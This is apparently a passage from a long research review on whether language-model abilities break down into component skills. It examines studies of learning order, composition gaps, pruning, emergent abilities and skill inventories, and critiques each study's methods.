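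Consider the task of turning "run" into "RUNNING". It seems to have two components, forming the "-ing" word and writing in capitals. The task breaks down cleanly into these two if three conditions hold:

1. The components are necessary: a model can't write "RUNNING" unless it can do both.
2. The components are sufficient: a model that can do both can write "RUNNING" without learning anything else.
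3. The components are separable: we can find the part of the model that forms "-ing" words and remove it, after which the model can neither write "RUNNING" nor form "-ing" words, but can still write in capitals.

Real models are rarely perfect at anything, so these conditions hold to a degree. If a model forms "-ing" words correctly 90 per cent of the time and capitals 80 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, it should write "RUNNING" correctly 72 per cent of the time. A much lower figure would be evidence that the task needs something beyond these two skills, while a much higher one would suggest that the model has another way of doing it.

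### Which tasks models learn first

If components are necessary, models should learn them no later than the composites. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests a version of this claim, the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that models learn skills in a stable order, from components to composites, and that different models share that order. The test uses 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, giving a plural and naming a country's capital, and 38 composites that chain simple tasks together. The researchers built the composites themselves, so they knew which simple tasks went into each. They stress that this knowledge is about how the tasks were designed, not how any model works.

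The study covered nine models with 410 million to 13 billion weights from four families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia), using about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model's training. In the main analysis, a task emerges at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes 80 per cent. Copying and simple pronoun questions emerged early, followed by changing the case of letters, then plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks and composites.

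The researchers report 76 comparisons of a composite with its two "parent" tasks. In 54 of them, the composite emerged no earlier than either parent. In 19 it emerged before one parent (a "weak inversion"), and in three before both (a "strong inversion"). They do not explain how 38 composites produce 76 comparisons.

If the three tasks emerged in random order, the composite would come last in about a third of the comparisons, or roughly 25, which is far fewer than 54. But the test favours this result in two ways. It counts ties as the predicted order, and ties are likely with so few checkpoints. It also counts composites that never emerge, because the researchers treat any task that never emerges as emerging at the end of training. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing a word, and accuracy on these was usually zero throughout training.

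The 80 per cent threshold also makes composites appear to be learned later than their components, even if the model needs no extra training to combine them. If errors are independent, a model needs about 89 per cent accuracy on each of two components to reach 80 per cent on the composite. It will therefore normally cross the threshold on the components first, regardless of how it works internally. The order of learning would be better evidence of dependence if composites followed their own components more reliably than other simple tasks of similar difficulty.

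The inversions are more informative, since they seem to show models doing a composite without one of its parts. All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. The simple version of this task uses whole sentences ("the cat went up the tree" → "t"), while the chained versions use single words (AFGHANISTAN → "a"). A model may well find the first letter of a word easier than the first letter of a sentence, in which case the simple task would not really be a component of the composite.

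### Agreement between models

The researchers compared models using rank correlation, which measures how similar the order of the tasks is for two models. This analysis included a tenth model, Pythia 2.8B, for a total of 45 pairs. The mean correlation was 0.81 and the lowest was 0.64. These correlations are high for models that differ so much in size and training data.

The agreement depends on how one defines emergence. The researchers also tried relative thresholds, under which a task emerges when the model reaches a certain fraction of its own best accuracy on that task. For the nine models, or 36 pairs, the correlations were:

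| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80 per cent, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80 per cent of the model's best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The researchers prefer absolute thresholds, with good reason. If one model peaks at 10 per cent accuracy on a task and another at 90 per cent, then under the last definition in the table the task emerges at 8 per cent accuracy in the first model and 72 per cent in the second. The first model can hardly do the task even at its peak, so the two points don't mark the same event.

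Absolute thresholds are also flawed, because they mix the order of learning with the difficulty of the tasks. If two models fail the same tasks, those tasks come last for both, even if the models learn everything else in unrelated orders. Suppose both models fail to learn the same 40 of the 91 tasks and learn the other 51 in random order. The expected correlation between their orders is then 0.81. With only 12 tasks that neither model learns, it is 0.34. Shared difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the observed correlation, but it could explain much of it. Relative thresholds remove some of this effect, so the lower figures may better indicate whether models learn tasks in the same order.

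Another way to test the order is to change what a model learns first. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained a small model on formal logic before any ordinary text. The model learned to predict the next step in derivations generated from 247 rules of inference, over about 2.5 billion tokens. The researchers then kept the body of the network, replaced the parts that convert tokens to and from numbers, and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared it with a model trained only on the text and with two others that started on different symbolic data, one on nested brackets and one on operations such as sorting.

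On 17 tasks from the implicit curriculum suite, the logic-first model reached a mean accuracy of 80 per cent with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the text-only model. It finished at 87.4 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the text-only model. However, the two models' orders of learning correlated at 0.80, about the same as the average between unrelated models in the earlier study. Across all six pairs of the four models, the correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.90.

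The data suggest, but don't establish, that logic sped up learning and left its order much the same. Each comparison covers only 10 to 15 tasks, with one training run per condition. A correlation of 0.80 over 14 tasks is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.45 to 0.94. The comparison also covers all the tasks together, so it doesn't show whether logic changed the order of composites relative to their own components.

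The choice of tasks in this experiment may also help explain the inversions. Cheng and colleagues kept the 17 tasks on which at least one model reached 80 per cent accuracy. These include changing a word's case and then giving its first letter, but not the simple task of giving a first letter. They also include reversing a word and then giving its last letter, but neither of those steps as a separate task. The last letter of a reversed word is the first letter of the original, so a model can answer correctly without reversing anything, even though the designers made reversal a component of the task.

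### Predicting a composite from its parts

The implicit curriculum study also includes a test relevant to whether component skills are sufficient for a composite ability. If a composite is nothing more than its components, we should be able to predict how accuracy on it changes during training from the changes in accuracy on simple tasks.

For each task, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity just before it answered, over prompts it answered correctly. They then held out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at each stage of training from the other tasks' accuracy at that stage, with weights that depended on how similar the tasks' internal activity was. They did this for 26 composites, after dropping tasks whose accuracy hardly changed. The predictions were off by about 10 percentage points on average when they used all the other tasks, and by 24 points when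 they used only simple tasks. The error was larger with only simple tasks for all nine models.

The researchers call this a "composition bottleneck", meaning that composite abilities share something that their components lack. An obvious candidate is the ability to chain two operations together. If models have to learn this separately, mastering the components is not enough for the composite ability.

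The case looks weaker on the other measure of prediction accuracy, the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, which depends on the curves' shape and not their height. Its average across models fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, and for two models it rose. So performance on the simple tasks predicted fairly well when a composite task would improve, but not how high its accuracy would be.

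This is what we would expect if a composite's accuracy were just the product of its components' accuracies. A weighted sum of two components' curves can't in general reproduce their product, whereas the curves of other composites already reflect the lower accuracy that comes from combining skills. The full set of tasks also contains some composites that are very similar to the held-out one. If the held-out task is to translate a word into Spanish and write it in capitals, the full set includes the same task for French, and the simple set does not. A better test of the bottleneck would multiply the two components' curves and check whether the composite falls below the result, because only a shortfall would show that the model needs something more than the components.

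### Learning a composite with and without its parts

We can't easily remove a skill from a language model's training data, because ordinary text exercises most skills all the time, but we can do this with toy tasks. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) extended the sparse parity tasks from work on the quanta hypothesis so that tasks could be combined. There were four tasks, each with four hidden positions. When the control bits for all four tasks were on, the network had to give the parity of all 16 positions.

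Of 40 networks trained from different random starts on equal numbers of examples of the four component tasks and the composite, 27 learned the composite within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, even though all their examples were composites, compared with one in five for the first group.

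The parity of 16 bits is the parity of four 4-bit parities, so a network that has learned these components only needs to combine four answers. A network that hasn't learned them has to find all 16 positions at once. There are about 640,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Parity becomes much harder to learn as the number of positions grows, although networks don't search through these possibilities one by one.

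If this explanation is right, the network should need at least two hidden layers, one to compute the small parities and another to combine them. Networks with a single hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to give the network as many weights as the two-layer version did not help, and 16 of 40 succeeded. Yet the single-layer networks did far better than those trained on the composite alone. They had no later layer to combine the component answers, so training on the components must also have helped in some other way. Michaud and colleagues note this but don't explain it.

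The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that learning the components can be necessary for learning the composite, at least within a realistic amount of training. It is much weaker evidence that the finished network uses the components whenever it performs the composite. The network may need them only during learning, as an arch needs scaffolding only while it is being built. The same caution applies to the logic experiment, where training on derivations helped models to form plurals, although formal logic is not normally considered a component of pluralisation.

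The experiment also gives some evidence that learning the component skills is not enough to learn the composite. Thirteen of the 40 networks never learned the composite, although they saw the same mixture of tasks as the others. They had probably learned the components, since the networks learned these first, but not how to combine them.

Parity is an extreme case because knowing only some of the positions doesn't help at all, and Michaud and colleagues themselves call the task "fairly contrived". Even for parity, networks don't always need to learn the components first. When Minniti and colleagues made child tasks much more common than their parent tasks, their networks learned most of the child tasks first. A composite may need its components only when it is too hard or too rare for the network to learn directly.

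### Removing one ability and keeping another

Michaud and colleagues also tested whether they could separate two composites inside one network. They trained networks on six component tasks, three of which combined into composite A and the other three into composite B. The two composites had no hidden positions in common. The researchers then tried to delete neurons so that the network kept A and lost B.

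Researchers measured how much the loss on task A changed when they switched off each neuron, then deleted neurons in order, starting with those that mattered least. Accuracy on A fell quickly. They then trained the pruned network on A for 1,000 more steps. This is too few to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery means that part of the original mechanism survived. When they pruned as many neurons as they could while still recovering 98 per cent accuracy on A, they could often recover some accuracy on task B as well.

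The researchers repeated the experiment with several random starts and network sizes, and the two composites were much more entangled in some networks than in others. Pruning removed B for good in only some of the networks. The tasks were the same each time, so in these networks separability depended partly on the random start and not only on the skill. An inventory that counted only separable skills could list A and B as two skills in one network but not in another.

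The researchers could also make the abilities separable. They trained the network further on A alone for 10,000 steps, with a penalty on the overall size of each neuron's weights, which pushes the network to use as few neurons as possible. Afterwards they could prune more neurons and still keep A, and they could not recover B at any level of pruning.

This result shows that a network can do A without the machinery for B. It doesn't show that A and B were separate in the original network, because the extra training rearranged it, and training only on A while pushing the network to shrink favors discarding B. The experiment also separates two unrelated composites, whereas clean decomposition requires separating the components of a single composite. To test this, one would remove the first component of A and check that the network loses A but keeps the second and third components. Components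 that work together seem less likely to separate cleanly than unrelated tasks.

The evidence is even less clear in a real language model. Michaud and colleagues specialised Llama 3.2 1B in Python code by pruning the parts that seemed to matter least for Python, then retraining the model to recover its performance. After enough retraining, pruning at random worked about as well. With half of the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions of the model's internal state removed, the model pruned by importance matched the original's loss of about 1.3, and the model pruned at random reached 1.301.

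This method found no distinct set of Python parts, but it relied on a quick estimate of importance. For the dimensions of the internal state, this estimate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the measured effect of deleting a dimension. For neurons the correlation was 0.80, so the failure to find "Python neurons" is more meaningful. One possible reason for that failure is that a model spreads each skill over many neurons. Michaud and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model's intelligence may come from a single algorithm and not from many task-specific mechanisms, which would leave much less to separate.

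### Whether the model works out the intermediate step

A model could have all the component skills of a composite ability and still not use them. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied this with 18 two-step tasks in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* In one task, the model is given a film's title and must name the year its director was born. For *Cape Fear*, the first step gives Martin Scorsese and the second gives 1942. In other tasks, the model must give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, or add 10 to a number and double the result. The model sees ten example questions with answers, then a new question.

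First they measured how often the components were sufficient. They took the cases in which a model got both steps right separately, and counted how often it got the combined question wrong. This share is called the compositionality gap. For Llama 3 with three billion weights, it ranged from 20 per cent on some tasks to 100 per cent on others. Across tasks, the share of cases in which this model knew both steps was completely uncorrelated with the share in which it also got the combination right. On four representative tasks, the gap shrank with size and with reasoning, meaning that a model writes out its working before it answers:

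| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini, which reasons | 49% | 18% |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may differ in current ones. Part of the gap also arises because the model had to guess the task from the examples, rather than from any difficulty in combining steps. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 with 70 billion weights came much closer to closing it. The results for reasoning models also suggest that whether the component skills are enough depends on the test conditions. A model that can write down "Martin Scorsese" and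 then refer back to it only has to do one step at a time.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked for the intermediate step inside the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, as though that layer were the last. If the model works out the director before the year, "Martin" should rise towards the top of the ranking in some middle layer. They looked only at cases where the model got both steps right separately, and concentrated on those where it also got the combination right.

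Whether the model showed signs of an intermediate step depended on the task. When it translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared clearly in the middle layers. When it gave a director's year of birth, there was no sign of the director. Even similar tasks could differ, as adding 10 and doubling left different traces from adding 100 and doubling. In 82 per cent of individual cases, the signal for the intermediate step was either very weak or strong. The presence of this signal was only weakly related to accuracy, so the model could get the right answer with or without it.

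The absence of a signal doesn't prove that the model skipped the step, because it could represent the director in a form the logit lens can't read. A second reading technique gave broadly similar results, and an intervention gave further support. The researchers took the internal state from a run in which the model was translating the opposite of one word into German, and inserted it into a run in which it was translating the opposite of another word into Spanish. The score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, and the score of the Spanish word for the first word's opposite rose by 0.20, which is what we would expect if the inserted state contained that opposite and the model went on to translate it. The rise was small, though, and the score of the German answer rose slightly more (0.24), so the inserted state also carried something about the German task. The intervention had visibly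 different effects in cases without a clear signal for the intermediate step.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also found a property that predicts which route the model takes. For some relations between words, adding the same list of numbers to any question's embedding gives roughly the embedding of the right answer. The better a single shift of this kind fitted a two-step task, the fewer signs of the intermediate step they found. The fit accounted for 65 per cent of the variation between tasks in the three-billion-weight Llama 3, and an average of 66 per cent across five models. However, only 12 of the 18 tasks had enough correct answers to include for Llama 3, and the figure fell to 30 per cent with the second reading technique, so the relationship is plausible but its strength is uncertain.

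If the model does go straight from film to year, it has a third ability that the two-skill inventory omits. It can name a film's director, give a director's year of birth, and give the year for a film without using either of the other abilities. Removing its knowledge of who directed *Cape Fear* might then leave the answer 1942 unchanged, whereas removing its knowledge of opposites should also make it fail at the translation in the opposites task. Even within one model, two composite abilities that seem to have the same structure can differ in whether they break down into component skills.

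### Badly chosen components

Someone who thinks abilities do decompose can blame most of these failures on the choice of components, and in some cases this is clearly fair. Taking the first letter of a sentence was probably the wrong component for a task about words, and reversal was the wrong component for a task that has a shortcut. Neurons may also be the wrong place to look for separate skills, since interpretability researchers have found that most of the features they can identify are spread over many neurons. Abilities that look entangled at the level of neurons might be separable by removing directions in the model's internal activity instead.

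If we may choose new components whenever the old ones fail, no result can count against decomposition. Similarly, no gradual loss curve can count against the quanta hypothesis if a token may depend on any number of quanta. Blaming a failure on the choice of components is informative only if we can identify the right components independently of the test.

Khandelwal and Pavlick hypothesize that a model's primitives are whatever it represents well after training, and that the model combines steps only to handle what it does not represent well. One could then measure how well a single shift fits each task, list the primitives in advance, and test the three conditions on composites that were not used to make the list. They propose, but did not test, that a model that has learned two steps as separate primitives should be able to combine each of them with other steps in ways it has never seen,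 while a model that has learned only the combination should not.

The hypothesis preserves decomposition but makes the primitives hard to list. Under it, going from a film to its director's year of birth may be a primitive, while going from a word to the Spanish for its opposite is not. The list of primitives would differ from any list a person would write much more than *STaD*'s two inventories of school maths skills differ from each other. It could also be very long, because a model could represent thousands of composites well enough for them to count as primitives.

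Another way to rescue decomposition is to count the ability to chain components as one more skill. A model with that skill should be able to chain almost anything it knows. The three-billion-weight Llama 3 does not fit this prediction well, because its compositionality gap ran from 20 to 100 per cent depending on the task. Some of that spread must come from how easily the model can guess each task from the examples, and a test with explicit instructions on all 18 tasks would show how much. If a large spread remained, we would have to suppose different chaining skills for different pairs of components. The 53 simple tasks in the implicit curriculum suite form 2,756 ordered pairs, and an inventory with a chaining skill for even a tenth of them would be longer than the list of composites it was supposed to replace.

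## How the choice of skill inventory changes findings about emergence and composition

Claims that an ability emerged suddenly, or that a model combined skills in a way that did not appear in its training, depend heavily on what the researcher counts as one skill. The same answers from the same model can support or undermine either claim under different skill inventories.

### Bundling sharpens and averaging smooths

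Suppose three models of increasing size write a four-digit answer one digit at a time, and get each digit right with a probability of 50, 80 and 95 per cent. If errors on different digits are independent, the models get the whole answer right 6, 41 and 81 per cent of the time. A researcher who lists one skill per digit sees accuracy start at half and improve by smaller amounts with each model, whereas one who lists "four-digit addition" sees an ability that the smallest model almost entirely lacks and the largest one has. The contrast is stronger with eight digits, where whole-answer accuracy is 0.4, 17 and 66 per cent.

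Averaging, by contrast, can make abrupt gains look gradual. Imagine a benchmark that gives equal weight to ten skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. Models acquire the first skill at one billion weights and another with each doubling in size, up to the tenth at 512 billion. At these sizes the average score rises by 10 percentage points per doubling, which makes a straight line against the logarithm of size, even though each skill appears abruptly. (Minniti and colleagues' average over 64 parity tasks fell smoothly for the same reason.) If models acquired all ten skills at the same size, the average would jump. So the shape of an average curve mostly reflects how far apart the skills appear. *EdgeBench* (2026) proves a formal version of this point, that many S-shaped learning curves, one per task, average into a single S-shaped curve if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds.

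Both effects can appear in one task. Suppose a small model adds each column of a three-digit sum correctly but never carries, and a slightly larger model also carries perfectly. If the numbers are random, the choice of what to score gives four different pictures of this one change:

| What the researcher scores | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sums | 30% | 100% |
| Units, tens and hundreds digits, averaged | 68.5% | 100% |
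| Sums with no carry into the tens or hundreds | 100% | 100% |
| Sums with such a carry | 0% | 100% |

Only the last row shows the change as an ability going from absent to present. To include that row, a researcher has to either suspect already that carrying is a skill or find it with a method such as POLCA.

Benchmark developers routinely choose how to group tasks into skills. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes grouping evaluation tasks by clustering 23,000 scores from 70 models. The developers chose the cut-off for the number of groups by hand, then moved a few tasks so that each group had one format. This grouping is reasonable for tracking progress, but a jump on one task can disappear into its group's average. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) proposes grouping benchmark questions by how their pass rates change with model size, since questions on the same theme can improve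 at very different sizes. This helps with forecasting, but it can't provide independent evidence that skills emerge abruptly, because each group is built from questions that improve at the same size.

### Whole answers or single tokens

The best-known dispute about emergence is partly about units. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. In the LaMDA family, the rise came only at 68 billion.

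Their list of abilities is itself a skill inventory, and its entries differ in breadth. Addition emerges twice on this list, because three-digit addition and subtraction form one entry, which GPT-3 acquires at 13 billion weights, and four- and five-digit problems form another, which it acquires at 175 billion. But the average over all 57 subjects of the MMLU test, from law to mathematics, is a single entry, and groups of 26 and 30 of these subjects make two more.

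Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their explanation starts from a scaling law for the loss on each token. If a model's loss is ℓ (measured with natural logarithms), it gives the correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ). If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, then

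accuracy on whole answers ≈ e^(−Lℓ)

So a smooth fall in ℓ can produce a steep rise in accuracy, and the rise is steeper for longer answers. For a five-token answer, losses of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 give accuracies of 0.7, 8 and 61 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, and use the formula as an approximation.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When whole answers were scored, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. The paper also adds test questions, since 100 questions cannot reliably detect an accuracy of half a per cent. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on whole answers.

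These results support the bundling explanation for arithmetic, but they don't show what happens between the sizes tested. The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, so the last was 26 times larger than the one before it. A skill such as carrying could appear suddenly between the last two sizes without leaving a visible break in a curve drawn through four points. Averaging over digits would also shrink any such break, as in the table above.

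The two arithmetic claims are compatible because they use different units. Wei and colleagues report that small GPT-3 models almost never get a whole sum right, while Schaeffer and colleagues report that small models get some of the digits right and that larger ones steadily get more. Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring whole answers may hide gradual progress, and found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved even among models whose scores were still near chance. Whole sums are the better unit for someone who needs a correct total, since a total with three of its four digits right is useless, but digits are better for forecasting because they show progress earlier.

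Wei and colleagues pointed out that bundling can't explain every case, because some emergent abilities involve choosing one option from a short list. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the jumps on these tasks to a threshold in the scoring. A model usually scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a small change in probability can flip the score. When they rescored LaMDA on such tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared. They also found that exact matching and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests.

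That concentration is strong evidence that scoring matters, but a second part of their analysis is weaker. Their emergence score divides the overall gain by the median change from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The median change is 10 points, so the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5, below the threshold for emergence despite the final 70-point jump.

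### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Several later papers looked for jumps using scores that have no threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test, C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve once a model's loss on ordinary text fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures during the training of one model with 3.6 million weights, including its vocabulary and the length of the words it wrote. These breaks are evidence of a sudden change in the model, but less clearly of a skill, since a skill inventory would not normally include writing longer words.

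A continuous score removes the threshold but doesn't divide the task into its component skills. Answering an MMLU question takes both knowledge of the subject and the ability to answer in the required format, and the probability of the correct option depends on both. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) partly separated the two in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and retrained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies scored near zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the copies split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25 per cent or more. With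 more than 20 per cent, every copy scored around or above the level of guessing.

The models near zero had failed to learn the format. The gap between the two groups therefore mainly reflects one narrow skill, producing a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, and is weak evidence about whether models acquire knowledge of law or history suddenly. Researchers using an inventory with a single entry for MMLU would attribute the jump to general knowledge. Because the rest of the network had already been trained, the experiment tested relearning and can't show how models first learn the format.

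*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it also holds when the prompt changes and when the data is divided differently. Dividing the data differently amounts to trying another skill inventory.

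### Repeating the training run

Most evidence on emergence comes from a single training run at each model size, which makes it hard to tell a real jump in ability from luck. Suppose the chance that a run learns a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five successive sizes. If we train one model at each size, we will see a single clean jump from failure to success about 57 per cent of the time, even though the chance of learning the skill rises steadily. The size at which the jump appears will vary between experiments. About 41 per cent of the time, a larger model will seem to have lost an ability that a smaller one had.

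Zhao and colleagues found roughly this pattern in addition. They trained small networks on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits, with 200 runs at each network size. The networks wrote the answer starting from the units digit and had markers to help line up the digits. At many sizes, some runs got most of the long sums right and others got hardly any right. The most common outcome jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the average accuracy and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Averaging over runs smooths out the jump, as averaging over skills does.

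Bundling the digits into one score could account for some of this split. If a network gets 90, 99 or 99.9 per cent of digits right, it gets 1, 67 or 96 per cent of 40-digit answers entirely right, so modest differences between runs could look like two separate groups. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by scoring each answer on the loss of its worst digit, which has no threshold and doesn't multiply the errors together. The runs still fell into two groups. Michaud and colleagues said repeated runs should give this kind of result if a single quantum is responsible, but it would also appear if the networks had to learn several things that tend to be learned together.

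No network with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer, learned to handle the longer sums. Some runs succeeded as soon as networks reached that minimum, but success became typical only in larger ones. Zhao and colleagues infer that the size at which an ability appears in a typical run can be well above the size that the ability requires. If so, saying that an ability "emerges at 13 billion weights" describes what usually happens under one training recipe. Wei and colleagues similarly noted 14 tests on which a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models with more than twice as many weights did not.

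Whether training runs learn the same skills also depends on how finely skills are divided. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten random starts each. Runs of the same size had much the same accuracy on standard tests, apart from two runs of the largest model that went wrong during training. But their agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, so two runs could get the same score by getting different questions right. The runs therefore learned the same skills if a whole test counts as one skill, but rather different ones if each question does, though some of the disagreement must come from questions that these small models could only guess.

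Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that training runs with different seeds came to agree faster and more reliably on common tokens and grammatical words than on rare tokens and content words. An inventory of grammatical skills will therefore probably look more stable across seeds than an inventory of facts.

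In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the finest units, single predictions, using Pythia checkpoints from ten random starts at the same five sizes. In one task, the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which it has to predict. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned the task, but at different points in training. Some of the smaller models never did. The probability of the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens, so the learning may have been less sudden than it appears.

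They also tested what had changed inside the model by copying attention patterns (which earlier tokens each head draws on) from the first checkpoint that succeeded into the checkpoint just before it. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier model lacked, at least for these simple tasks.

The copying task also shows how hard it can be to count skills. In the models with 410 million weights, different strings became easy to copy at different times. When Baherwani and colleagues compared the heads that mattered most for each string, on average 23 per cent were common to the strings, against 5 per cent expected by chance. In one model, the overlap was 7 per cent, against 5 per cent by chance. They suggest that a model may learn how to copy all at once but learn when to copy separately for different strings.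 Scoring one string at a time will show several sudden skills, while averaging over many strings may show one gradual skill.

Timing is not always random. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, which is an important part of how models copy. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that, in each of six training set-ups, they formed at nearly the same point across three runs with different random starts. Perhaps a mechanism can form at a predictable point in training while its use on a particular string depends on chance. But the two studies trained different models, which could also explain the difference.

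### Counting combinations

An inventory also determines how many combinations of skills there are. A list of 100 skills contains 75,287,520 different groups of five, and a list of 20 contains 15,504. If a training set has a million texts, each using five skills drawn at random, the average group from the shorter list occurs about 64 times, so practically every group will be in the training data. With the longer list, nearly 99 per cent of groups never occur. Even with the same model and texts, a researcher who tests a random group of five skills would therefore conclude that the combination is almost certainly absent from the training data if they use the longer list, and almost certainly present if they use the shorter one.

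The choice of skill inventory affects Arora and Goyal's argument that models must combine skills they have never seen together. The argument requires a long list of skills, and with only 20 it fails for groups of five. Their guarantee also gets stronger if each text uses more skills.

Long lists often contain overlapping skills, which inflates the count further. Suppose the 100 skills are really 20 skills, each listed under five names. Merging the duplicates reduces the 75 million groups to 21,699, less than 0.1 per cent of the original count, even if we include groups with fewer than five different skills. Real lists rarely overlap this much, but two of the 40 skills that *STaD* uses for school maths are "sequential quantity tracking" and "determining remaining quantity after consumption and distribution". A model that has combined the first with percentages has probably learned most of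 what it needs to combine the second with percentages.

Counting groups of skills without regard to order can also understate how much is new. Subtracting and then multiplying is a different procedure from multiplying and then subtracting, but both use the same two skills. If order matters, 20 skills give about 1.9 million sequences of five different skills. A claim that a model has composed skills in a new way is therefore much more convincing if the combination is still new after the researcher merges similar skills, and if the researcher describes the relevant training examples.

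### Missing steps and failures to combine

Suppose a model fails a problem that needs several skills. It may lack one of them, or it may have all of them and fail to use them together. *STaD*, from a team at IBM Research, is a method for separating these two explanations by giving the model part of the solution. It works as follows:

1. A strong "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, divides each problem into steps and works out the answer to each step.
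2. The teacher rewrites the problem several times. The first version supplies the answer to the first step, the second supplies the answers to the first two steps, and so on, up to all steps but the last. The team keeps a problem only if the teacher can solve every version of it.
3. The team groups the steps into a list of broader skills, again with the teacher's help.
4. The model under test attempts the original problem. If it fails, it attempts the rewritten versions, and the team records the smallest number of steps, k, that it needs help with. The skills in those k steps are its "bottleneck".

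In the team's example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each. The steps are to add 3 and 4, subtract the result from 16, and multiply by 2. If a model fails on the original problem, still fails when told that Janet uses seven eggs, but succeeds when also told that nine remain, k is 2. The team concludes that the model can multiply but can't combine subtraction with multiplication.

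For comparison, the team also tests each step on its own. If a model usually passes a step in isolation but needs help with it inside a problem, the team counts this as a failure to combine. If the model also fails the step in isolation, the component is missing.

The team applied the method to six models with between two and eight billion weights, on school maths, harder maths, and questions about dates and times. Models with similar scores often had different weaknesses. Qwen2.5 3B and Granite 3.3 8B both solved about 32 per cent of the date and time questions. But on questions about finding when two people are both free and counting possible meeting times, Qwen failed 23 per cent even with all the help available, while Granite failed 8 per cent. To check where the help came from, the team replaced the supplied answers with placeholders. The models then solved only 8 to 14 per cent of the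 problems they had solved with the real answers, so the help came mostly from the answers and not from rewording the problem.

The bottleneck tells us less about combining skills than the team suggests, because the method always supplies steps in order, starting with the first. If a model fails Janet's problem only because it can't subtract, it will keep failing until it has the answers to the first two steps, and its bottleneck will be addition and subtraction together. That looks like trouble combining the two skills, though the model lacks only subtraction. Supplying the answer to the second step alone would distinguish a missing skill from a failure to combine skills.

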